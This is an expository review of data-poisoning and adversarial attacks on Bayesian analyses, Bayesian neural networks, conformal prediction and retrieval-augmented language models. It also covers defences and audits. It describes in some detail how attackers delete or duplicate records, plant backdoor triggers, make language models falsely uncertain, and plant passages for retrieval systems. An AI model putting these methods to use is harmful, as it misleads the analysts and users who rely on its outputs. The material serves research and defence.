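The Bayesian estimate moves almost exactly as far as the plain frequency, so it is just as wrong, and the analyst is also more certain than before. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6, the posterior mean is now about four standard deviations away from it.

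The extra certainty arises because the standard deviation depends on the number of tosses and the mean, but not on where the tosses came from. The posterior describes how uncertain the analyst should be if the model is right, and this model assumes that every reported toss happened. The 40 false tails therefore count as extra evidence, and the distribution narrows.

A stronger prior would help in this case. With a prior worth 500 earlier tosses, 60% of them heads, the false tails would move the estimate only from 0.600 to 0.563. But those 500 tosses are more data that the analyst has to trust, whether they come from an experiment or from judgement. If the coin really landed heads only 43% of the time, this prior would make the analyst equally slow to accept it.

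### How much one observation can move a conclusion

Real analyses have many parameters, and it is harder to see which observations matter. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, studied an attacker who cannot invent data but can delete or duplicate true records. They give each observation $z_i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the attacker leaves it alone, 0 if the attacker deletes it, and 2 if the attacker adds a copy. The posterior becomes

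$$p_w(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}.$$

With all the weights at 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Now let $h(\theta)$ be whatever the analyst wants to know, such as the effect of a drug or the cost of a decision. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, show that a small change in one weight alters the posterior average of $h$ at the rate

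$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\, \mathbb{E}_w[h(\theta)] = \operatorname{Cov}_w\big(h(\theta),\, \log p(z_i \mid \theta)\big).$$

So an observation's influence on a conclusion is the covariance between the two under the posterior. Giving an observation more weight shifts the posterior towards the parameter values that explain it well. If those values also have a high $h$, the average of $h$ goes up. If they have no tendency towards high or low $h$, the observation has almost no influence, however unusual it looks.

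For the coin, $h(\theta)$ is $\theta$ and the log-likelihood of a tail is $\log(1-\theta)$. Their covariance after the 100 honest tosses is $-61/102^2 \approx -0.0059$, and adding one tail lowers the mean by 0.0058. For 40 added tails, multiplying the covariance by 40 predicts a fall of 0.23, but the actual fall is 0.17 because each additional tail lowers the mean by less than the one before. The covariance is therefore reliable for predicting small changes but gives only a rough estimate of large ones.

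A narrow posterior gives an analysis some natural protection, because neither quantity varies much across it and their covariance is therefore small. Plenty of good data or a strong prior will narrow the posterior and reduce the influence of each observation. Diluting the poison with good data helps only if the attacker's share of the data shrinks, as in the experiments on general damage to language models.

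### Seven homes and twenty businesses

Naveiro and colleagues applied this to a decision about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, using survey data from 919 homes in Minnesota's 85 counties. A hypothetical regulator has to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work to lower its radon level. The work costs 2,000 in the study's monetary units, and the regulator orders it if the expected cost to health is higher.

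With the full data, the expected health cost was about 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. The attacker, perhaps a developer, could delete homes from the survey, except those in Lake County. Deleting seven homes in five other counties, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected cost to about 1,976 and reversed the decision.

Homes in other counties matter because the model is hierarchical, so each county's estimate draws partly on the others. Such models are popular because this sharing gives sensible estimates for counties with few measurements, but it also lets a deletion in one county affect the others. The deletions lowered Lake County's predicted radon level and narrowed the predicted spread of readings, which made the model more confident. The model predicts the logarithm of the radon level, and a step up on that scale adds more radon than an equal step down removes. Narrowing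 the spread therefore lowers the average level and with it the expected cost.

Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its decision was close, with the health cost only 9% above the cost of the work. An attacker might find most other decisions in the survey much harder to reverse. The attacker also has full knowledge of the data, the prior, the likelihood and the regulator's costs, and must have access to the stored records to delete any of them. An insider might have this knowledge and access, but someone who can only send emails or publish web pages would not.

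An attack on data from a microcredit trial in Mexico is more striking, because it changed far less of the data. Carreau and colleagues analysed the trial's 16,560 businesses with a simple model of the effect of credit on profit. The posterior mean of the effect was −4.71, with a standard deviation of 6.02, so the data gave no good reason to think that credit helped. After 20 deletions and duplications (0.12% of the records), the mean was 6.28 and the standard deviation 3.22. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% probability under the model, was now entirely above zero.

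As with the coin, the false conclusion came with more certainty, although this time the attacker had hardly changed the amount of data. This is probably because the changes affected the model's estimate of how noisy profits are. The analysis of this trial was fragile even before the attack, because the data include at least one extreme value, and deleting that value alone would substantially raise the estimated effect.

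Attackers can also target the reported uncertainty. In a simulation with 100 data points, Carreau and colleagues doubled a parameter's standard deviation with 25 changes, and reduced it by about a quarter with 35 or more. A wide posterior may therefore result from an attack, for instance one meant to make a real danger look unproven, and the data may have been poisoned even when the posterior is narrow.

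### What made these attacks harder

Carreau and colleagues tested several conditions on Boston house prices, with an attacker who wanted to hide the effect of the number of rooms. Changing 30 of 404 records moved the estimated effect from 3.2 to 0.8. Keeping the prior secret would not have helped much, because attacks designed for one prior worked about as well against models with another, as long as none of the priors was very strong.

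A very strong prior did help. With a prior centred on 3.0 and a variance of 0.01, the attacks lowered the estimate only to between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 under two weaker priors. But 3.0 was close to what the clean data showed, and a strong prior centred far from that value would have distorted the estimate even without an attack.

Clean measurements also made the analysis harder to attack. In simulated data with little noise, changing 10 of 100 points had hardly any effect, because all the points agreed and the attacker had nothing to select. Noisy data contain true observations that support a wrong conclusion, so an attacker can strengthen that conclusion just by choosing which records to delete or duplicate.

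### Using the same calculation as an audit

An analyst can calculate the same covariances before publishing a result, using only samples from the posterior, which most Bayesian software already produces. They can then estimate how few records would have to be missing for the conclusion to change, and look closely at those records.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed an audit of this kind for conventional statistics. They found that removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results from prominent economics papers, even when the standard errors were small. Standard errors are the usual non-Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Like Bayesian measures, they capture the uncertainty from having a limited sample but don't automatically show how much the result depends on a few particular records.

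Such an audit can find a weakness but can't rule one out. The change that the analyst sees after removing the suspect records and repeating the analysis is a lower limit on what the worst possible deletion could do, because some other combination might do more. A certified defence gives the opposite kind of limit, guaranteeing that no attacker can succeed with up to a stated number of changes. An audit is also limited to the data that the analyst has. If an attacker has already deleted seven homes from the data, the covariances of the remaining 912 won't identify them, although they may show that the decision is close enough to deserve a second look.

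### Likelihoods that limit each observation

A better protection against extreme values is to change the likelihood, which determines how strongly each observation counts. Suppose an analyst estimates an average $\theta$ from readings whose errors follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the posterior has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the covariance formula gives a reading at $y$ a pull of

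$$\frac{v\,(y-m)}{\sigma^2}.$$

A single extreme reading can move the estimate of $\theta$ as far as the attacker likes. The normal distribution treats readings many standard deviations from the average as almost impossible, so when one appears, the model shifts $\theta$ to make it less improbable.

Heavy-tailed distributions treat large errors as rare but unsurprising. A common choice is Student's t distribution, with a scale $\sigma$ and a number $\nu$ that sets how heavy the tails are. The pull is then approximately

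$$\frac{v\,(\nu+1)(y-m)}{\nu\sigma^2 + (y-m)^2},$$

which rises at first but falls back towards zero as $y$ gets further away. The table shows how far one false reading would move the estimate if 100 honest readings were centred on 0, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 4$.

| False reading | Shift with normal errors | Shift with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
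| 100 | 1.0 | 0.0007 |

Other models limit an outlier's influence but don't reduce it again as the outlier becomes more extreme. *Approximate Gibbs sampler for Bayesian Huberized lasso* (2022) used the posterior covariance to measure how a single outlier affects a regression whose likelihood penalises large errors less steeply than the normal distribution does. The outlier's influence was bounded, and a setting in the model controlled its size.

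Generalised Bayesian inference takes the idea further. It replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss function $\ell$, chosen so that no single observation dominates:

$$p(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)\Big).$$

Statisticians judge these methods by the posterior influence function, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces to work by Ghosh and Basu in 2016. Let $\mathbb{P}_n$ stand for the observed data, and replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of them with copies of a single point $z$. The influence function is the rate at which the posterior changes as this share rises from zero:

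$$\text{PIF}(z, \theta) = \frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\; p\big(\theta \mid (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{P}_n + \varepsilon\,\delta_z\big)\Big|_{\varepsilon = 0},$$

where $\delta_z$ is a dataset consisting only of $z$. If this rate has an upper limit that holds for every possible $z$, no extreme value can have an unlimited effect. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) proves that such a limit exists for its own method, which estimates the contamination along with the model.

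### False data that look normal

The guarantee concerns a vanishingly small amount of contamination at one point. An attacker can instead use many points, none of which need be extreme. In the table above, a false reading of 2 has about the same pull under both models. Forty such readings among 100 genuine ones would shift the estimate substantially under either model, although each lies well within the range of genuine readings. Limiting the pull of one observation prevents an attacker from moving the estimate far with a few extreme values, but the pulls of many ordinary values still add up.

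The coin is the extreme case because a toss can only be heads or tails. A false tail is therefore never an outlier, and a heavy-tailed likelihood, which gives outliers less weight, doesn't help. Koh and colleagues' poisoned data got past data filters for a similar reason.

There is some evidence of this from real data too, though it concerns deleting data. Naveiro and colleagues studied 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, where soil that flooded often seemed to contain more zinc. Deleting 20 samples (13%) reduced the estimated effect from 0.42 to 0.05, and the credible interval now included zero. The deleted samples were spread along the river and were not just the obvious outliers. Deleting the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for an effect was much less effective, which suggests that the attack depended on which samples were deleted together.

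Neither attack paper tested a heavy-tailed likelihood, so its value against a deliberate attacker is partly inferred. It would probably have made the microcredit result less fragile, because that result depended on extreme profits. It seems less promising for the soil samples. It can also do harm where true extremes matter. A regulator may need to know about a few very high radon readings, and a model that discounts them could leave people living in dangerous houses.

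Another approach is to include the attacker in the model. Naveiro and colleagues say that Bayesian defences of this kind exist for evasion attacks, and that extending them to poisoning is a natural next step. The coin example suggests that such defences might make the analyst's estimate less precise. Suppose the analyst has 60 heads and 80 tails, and suspects that up to 40 of the reported tosses are false without knowing which. The genuine tosses gave 20 heads in 100 if all 40 false reports were heads, and 60 in 100 if they were all tails. The frequency of heads among the genuine tosses could therefore be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60.

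That range contains the correct figure, unlike any reasonable interval around the confident estimate of 0.43, but it is too wide to show which side the coin favours. More tosses from the same sources wouldn't narrow it if the same share of them might be false. The analyst would need to know more about the reports, such as who made them or whether anyone else saw the tosses.

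## Bayesian neural networks and confidence scores under attack

The coin had one parameter, and its posterior was easy to calculate. A neural network has thousands to billions of parameters, and many settings of them can fit the same data. Those settings may give different predictions for a manipulated input, so a Bayesian neural network, which averages over them, might become less certain where an ordinary network would be confidently wrong. Most tests of this idea use evasion attacks, which don't change the training data. There is less evidence on poisoning, where false data affect which settings fit.

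### Approximating a distribution over weights

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a neural network, so researchers approximate it. The most faithful common method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which moves through possible settings of the weights and spends more time where the posterior is higher. With unlimited time, its samples would follow the true posterior. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters.

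Variational inference works for larger networks. The developer picks a simple family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and training looks for the member $q$ of that family closest to the posterior. In practice it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where $D$ is the data and $w$ the weights. The first term rewards settings that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. This is much cheaper than HMC, but a simple family can miss many settings that fit equally well. A cheaper method still, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of a network and treats the varying outputs as samples.

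With any of these methods, the prediction is an average over $n$ sampled networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, w_i).$$

The entropy of this average measures the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks leaves the part that comes from disagreement between them. Suppose half the networks give a photograph a 99% chance of showing a dog and the other half give it a 99% chance of showing a cat. The average is 50–50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and 0.92 bits of that come from disagreement. If every network had given 50–50 odds, the total would also be 1 bit, but none of it would come from disagreement. Researchers hoped this measure of disagreement, which ordinary networks lack, would expose manipulated inputs.

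### Why averaging might stop an evasion attack

Many evasion attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change the pixels so that the loss rises fastest. The simplest takes a single step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit $\epsilon$.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that these gradients cancel out in an ideal Bayesian network. Real photographs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel patterns. Suppose an enormous network has learned from unlimited data and makes no errors on that surface. Moving along the surface can't raise its loss, so its gradient must point away from the surface. But the data say nothing about what happens there. For every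 network whose loss rises in one direction off the surface, there is another that fits the data equally well and whose loss rises in the opposite direction. If the prior favours neither, both have the same posterior weight, and the average gradient is

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \big\rangle_{p(w \mid D)} = 0 .$$

An attacker who follows the average gradient then has no direction to follow, even though each sampled network is vulnerable by itself.

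The 2020 paper presented this as a theorem but proved only that the opposite network exists. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the same work, describes the earlier cancellation claim as a conjecture and proves it for infinitely wide networks, assuming the data surface is flat. The result concerns only the gradient at points on the surface. A zero gradient at one point doesn't rule out a steep rise a short distance away, and an attack with many steps can search there.

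The early experiments supported the argument. Carbone and colleagues trained networks with HMC on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. As they averaged over more samples, the gradients shrank towards zero. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the digit network still classified 97% of images correctly. Random changes of the same size lowered its accuracy to 85%. They took this as evidence that the gradients had become useless to an attacker. It could equally have been a sign that the attack was not working properly, since a working attack should do more damage than random noise.

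Carbone and colleagues also trained more than 1,000 networks and found that the more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust, the reverse of the pattern in ordinary networks. This relationship was not clear in the variational networks. They acknowledged that real networks never reach the ideal limit, that nobody could measure how close a network was to it, and that they had tried only two kinds of attack.

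### Repeating the attacks without the errors

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these results and found several errors that had weakened the attacks. Very large numbers inside the networks overflowed, so many gradients came out as exactly zero. The code also applied softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, twice instead of once.

Another error was to average the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. The difference is easy to see for the usual loss, $-\log p$. If $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the right answer, and $\bar{p}$ is the average, then

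$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar{p}) = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x(-\log p_i).$$

The correct attack therefore gives more weight to networks that still assign a high probability to the right answer. A plain average weights all networks equally, so much of the attack is wasted on those it has already fooled. In Carbone and colleagues' ideal limit, every network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and the two calculations agree. The error therefore affects the experiments but not the theory, which Feng and colleagues do not dispute.

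With the errors fixed, accuracy on digits under PGD was 2.2% for the HMC network, compared with the reported 97%, and 0.1% for the variational network, compared with 93.8%. Part of the drop may come from a stronger attack, since the new version took 40 steps instead of 15. The results table doesn't state how much each pixel could change. But Feng and colleagues also trained their own HMC network on Fashion-MNIST and attacked it with the same per-pixel limit of 0.1 that Carbone and colleagues used. Its accuracy was 6.7%, compared with 82.6% in the earlier paper. The two networks had different designs, but that difference can hardly explain so large a gap.

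Feng and colleagues' own tests also included ordinary networks of the same design:

| Images (limit on change per pixel) | Network | Accuracy without attack | Single-step attack | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3) | Bayesian, HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST (0.3) | Ordinary | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1) | Bayesian, HMC | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1) | Ordinary | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
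| CIFAR-10 (0.03) | Bayesian, variational | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.03) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network looks almost twice as robust as the ordinary one under the single-step attack, but the difference nearly disappears under the stronger attack. Feng and colleagues also found no significant advantage for the Bayesian network when the changes to the pixels were smaller.

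These networks don't meet several of the theory's assumptions. Their data are limited, their layers have a finite width, and the HMC network that Feng and colleagues retested misread about 4% of clean digits, whereas the proof requires no errors. Poor approximation of the posterior is probably not the main problem, because HMC, which approximates it most faithfully, did no better than an ordinary network.

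A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were uncertain about the images that fool it. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, withheld the most uncertain predictions, and averaged the accuracy on the rest over many rejection thresholds. On this measure a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50, and a detector that always rejects the clean images first scores 12.5. Against an attack aimed at both the label and the uncertainty, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) scored 60 on MNIST and 41 on Fashion-MNIST. The other Bayesian methods scored between 17 and 29 on all three datasets, which means they were more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. An attack aimed only at the label was enough to cause most of this damage.

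Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) report an apparently contrary result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*. When each pixel could change by at most 0.1, PGD reduced an ordinary classifier of German road signs to 2.4% accuracy, while Bayesian versions stayed between 73% and 79%. But they designed every attack against the ordinary network and then tried the same images on the Bayesian ones, so the result shows that the attacks transferred badly. To attribute this to Bayesian averaging, they would also have needed to test the images on a second, separately trained ordinary network, which might have resisted just as well.

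### Backdoors that Bayesian networks learn

In principle, poisoning is a harder test than evasion. An evasion attack uses inputs that the training data cover poorly, so disagreement between networks could be a clue. Poisoning trains every network to respond to the trigger in the same way. A network that ignores the backdoor fits the poisoned data badly, so the posterior gives it little weight. Attacks on simpler Bayesian models, such as those by Carreau and colleagues and Naveiro and colleagues, also exploit the posterior's dependence on the data.

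In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues at Intel Labs tested this with BadNets-type triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They poisoned between 10% and 50% of the training images, far more than in most attacks described so far. The variational Bayesian network learned the backdoor at least as well as an ordinary network. With 10% poison, it gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of digits with the trigger, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 88.3% and 84.1%.

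They then asked whether the network's uncertainty could separate images with the trigger from clean ones. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which summarises how precise a detector remains as it catches more of its targets. An appendix also gives AUROC scores, on which 0.5 is guessing. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Share of training images poisoned | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
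|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, AUPR | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary network, AUPR | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Bayesian network, AUROC | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary network, AUROC | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The Bayesian network was a much better detector by AUPR, but it got worse as the number of poisoned images increased. Subedar and colleagues explain that the network then learned the poisoned distribution too, so the trigger no longer looked unusual.

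The AUROC figures cast doubt on the Bayesian network's advantage. On CIFAR-10, it never did much better than guessing. On MNIST, it did no better than the ordinary network at 10% poison (0.83 against 0.84) and worse at 20% (0.70 against 0.83).

The mix of test images may explain the conflict. The AUPR of random guessing equals the share of test images that count as targets. If clean images were the targets, and the test set had the same mix as the training set, guessing would score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The Bayesian network's scores in the first row are very close to those numbers. The paper doesn't state the mix, so this is a conjecture. AUROC is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on the mix.

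Another detector in the same study worked much better. It compared each image's internal representation in an ordinary network with those of clean images set aside by the researchers. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on MNIST and between 0.85 and 0.96 on CIFAR-10, and it did not fall steadily as the amount of poison increased. Subedar and colleagues attribute this to the clean images, which gave the detector a fixed reference. They think a Bayesian network would also need trustworthy training data to detect poison. A defender with enough trustworthy data might not need the suspect data.

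Pan and Mishra (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*, describe Bayesian neural networks as inherently immune to backdoors. They reason that random variation in the weights disrupts the response to a trigger. In their tests, a standard data-poisoning attack succeeded at most 42% of the time on IRIS, a small dataset about flowers, and less than 25% of the time on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Against ordinary networks, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the trigger was strong enough.

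This is hard to reconcile with Subedar and colleagues' 99.5%. The two studies used different datasets, network designs and triggers, so both sets of measurements may be right. But one Bayesian network that learns a backdoor almost perfectly is enough to refute the claim that such networks are inherently immune, while a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Pan and Mishra's explanation is also weak, because averaging over weights helps only if the networks being averaged disagree about the trigger.

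The same paper shows that the claim fails against a stronger attacker who can alter the model directly. This attack, called model poisoning, raised the success rate to 100% on all three of the paper's datasets. A customer therefore can't trust a Bayesian network from an unknown supplier any more than an ordinary one.

### Making a model doubt its right answers

Many organisations use a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An attacker could disrupt such a system without changing any answers.

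Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted a backdoor of this kind in four language models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. When a multiple-choice question contained the trigger, the model spread its probability almost evenly over the options but kept its original choice slightly ahead. Suppose a model gives one of six options a probability of 90% and each of the others 2%. The entropy is 0.70 bits. If the trigger changes this to 18% for the same option and 16.4% for each of the others, the answer is the same, so accuracy tests would show nothing wrong, but the entropy rises to 2.58 bits, almost the maximum for six options.

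Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions was enough for the attack to work. With the simplest trigger, it succeeded on 97.2% of test questions for the largest model and on 100% for the others. This was a lenient criterion, because any increase in uncertainty, however small, counted as a success. For three of the models, the attack also succeeded on all or nearly all medical questions, which were not part of the fine-tuning, but for Mistral-7B it succeeded on only 57.2% of them.

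The defences tested on Mistral-7B did little. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples left the attack's success rate at 100%, a filter that removes words that make the text harder to predict left it at 98%, and deleting a fifth of the parameters reduced it to 76.8%. None of these defences was designed for an attack on confidence. A developer could check for such an attack more directly by testing whether rewording a question changes the model's confidence but not its answer.

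The attacker in this study controls the model's training, including the loss function, so the results don't show that someone could do the same by publishing poisoned text. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and only false doubt. In a hospital that sends uncertain answers to a doctor, false doubt would waste the doctor's time, and staff might start to ignore the warnings. False confidence is more directly dangerous, and ordinary backdoors already produce it, as in the BadNets road-sign classifier.

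### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty without relying on the model's own probabilities. It gives a set of possible answers, built to include the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. It works with any classifier, Bayesian or not.

The method needs some labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, called the calibration set. A score $s(x, y)$ measures how well label $y$ suits input $x$, and is often simply the classifier's probability for that label. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

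$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \ge \tau \,\}, \qquad \Pr\big[\,y_{\text{true}} \in C(x)\,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha .$$

Suppose the target is 90% and there are 99 calibration images. The threshold is the tenth-lowest of the scores given to their correct labels. If a new image comes from the same source, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. The set misses that label only if its score falls in the ten lowest places, which has a 10% chance. The proof doesn't show that the classifier is good, because a bad classifier can also meet the target by producing larger sets.

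The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who can alter the calibration set can move the threshold, making the prediction sets so small that they miss the correct label or so large that they are useless. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that poisoned training data alone can't break the average guarantee if the calibration images are independent and clean. Poisoned training data can still change individual sets. The guarantee also doesn't cover backdoor attacks, because images with the trigger don't come from the same source as clean calibration images.

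Scholten and Günnemann protect individual prediction sets by extending Levine and Feizi's voting defence. A label's score depends on how many of the separately trained classifiers vote for it. They also split the calibration data into groups, build a prediction set from each, and keep only the labels that appear in enough of the sets.

One test on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, with a target of 90%. At those settings, a label enters the final set only if it appears in at least 18 of the 22 groups' sets. Each poisoned calibration image affects only one group, so an attacker needs five to remove a label that appears in all 22 sets. The test certified that over 93% of the final sets could not lose a label with four poisoned images. Adding a false label is harder. If it appears in at most two sets, 15 poisoned images could raise its count only to 17, and over 87% of the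 final sets were certified against additions with that many poisoned images. On clean data, the final sets included the right label 90.2% of the time. They contained 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6% were empty and had no label to lose.

Protection against poisoned training data was much weaker. With 100 classifiers, only about 34% of the sets were guaranteed to keep all their labels if four training images were poisoned. The share was about 31% when the attacker could poison three training images and three calibration images. Real attacks might do less damage. Each classifier had learned from a small part of the data, so the average set grew to 3.18 of the ten classes, which is often too many to be useful.

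Prediction sets might also help to detect poisoning. Two valid sets for the same input should almost always share a label, and *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) shows that a sufficiently effective attack causes them to share none.

The guarantee can also fail when nobody has tampered with the training or calibration data. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports tests in which language models saw other models' answers before giving their own. The researchers had calibrated the prediction sets for 90% coverage without those answers. When all the other models gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 73.9%. The tests did not involve poisoning, but planted passages that all repeat one falsehood could plausibly have a similar effect.

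### Confident answers from planted passages

Three tests from 2026 suggest that a retrieval system would often miss false passages if it relied on a drop in the language model's confidence to detect them.

In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B five retrieved passages per question and replaced two of them with passages made by the PoisonedRAG method. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The poisoned answers were more confident than the clean ones, and varied less when the model answered the same question ten times. That makes sense, because an attacker writes the passages to make one particular answer likely. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of poisoning would therefore flag the clean answers instead of the poisoned ones.

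The model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of the input affects the next token, gave a better signal. Ren and colleagues calculated the share $w_k$ of attention that each passage received, adjusted for its length, and the entropy of those shares:

$$H_{\text{doc}} = -\sum_{k} w_k \log w_k .$$

The entropy was lower after an attack because attention concentrated on the planted passages. A detector trained on this and related measures had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.93 on three sets of questions, and it also worked when the attack failed to change the answer. But all the planted passages came from PoisonedRAG, so the detector could be responding to the distinctive surface features that Kumar and Sahaym found in such passages. The detector also needs access to the model's internals.

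The tone of an answer is no more reliable. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions about common misconceptions, with three passages per question, and rated the wording of wrong answers from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). Wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher when all three passages were false than when the passages were clean, a change from mostly hedged to mostly assertive.

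The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Even with clean passages, GPT-4o got wrong 38% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. Any answer that failed to state the correct fact counted as wrong, so many of these errors may have been cautious non-answers. The study shows that poisoned passages lead to false answers stated assertively, but it doesn't show that they make the same mistake sound more confident.

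The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about British building rules, such as how wide an escape stair must be. Planted text lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points, so an engineer could not have picked out the wrong answers by their tone. The model's ratings of its own confidence also became less well calibrated.

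One defence stopped most attacks by refusing to answer. It checked each answer against its cited passages and withheld the answer if they didn't clearly support it. Configurations with this check refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean data. In the main experiment, the check never found that a passage contradicted an answer, only that it couldn't confirm one. Refusals can make any defence look good, even one that detects nothing. The undefended attack succeeded on 22% of questions, so refusing three-quarters of the questions at random would lower that to about 5.5%.

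A filter that admitted only documents on an approved list did not measurably reduce clean accuracy in the main configuration, although a variant lost 32 points. The filter doesn't judge whether a document is true, so in principle it also excludes a genuine amendment that nobody has registered yet. When He tested such an amendment, accuracy hardly changed, because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the system's knowledge graph. The filter didn't check the graph's descriptions, and planted text reached the model the same way.
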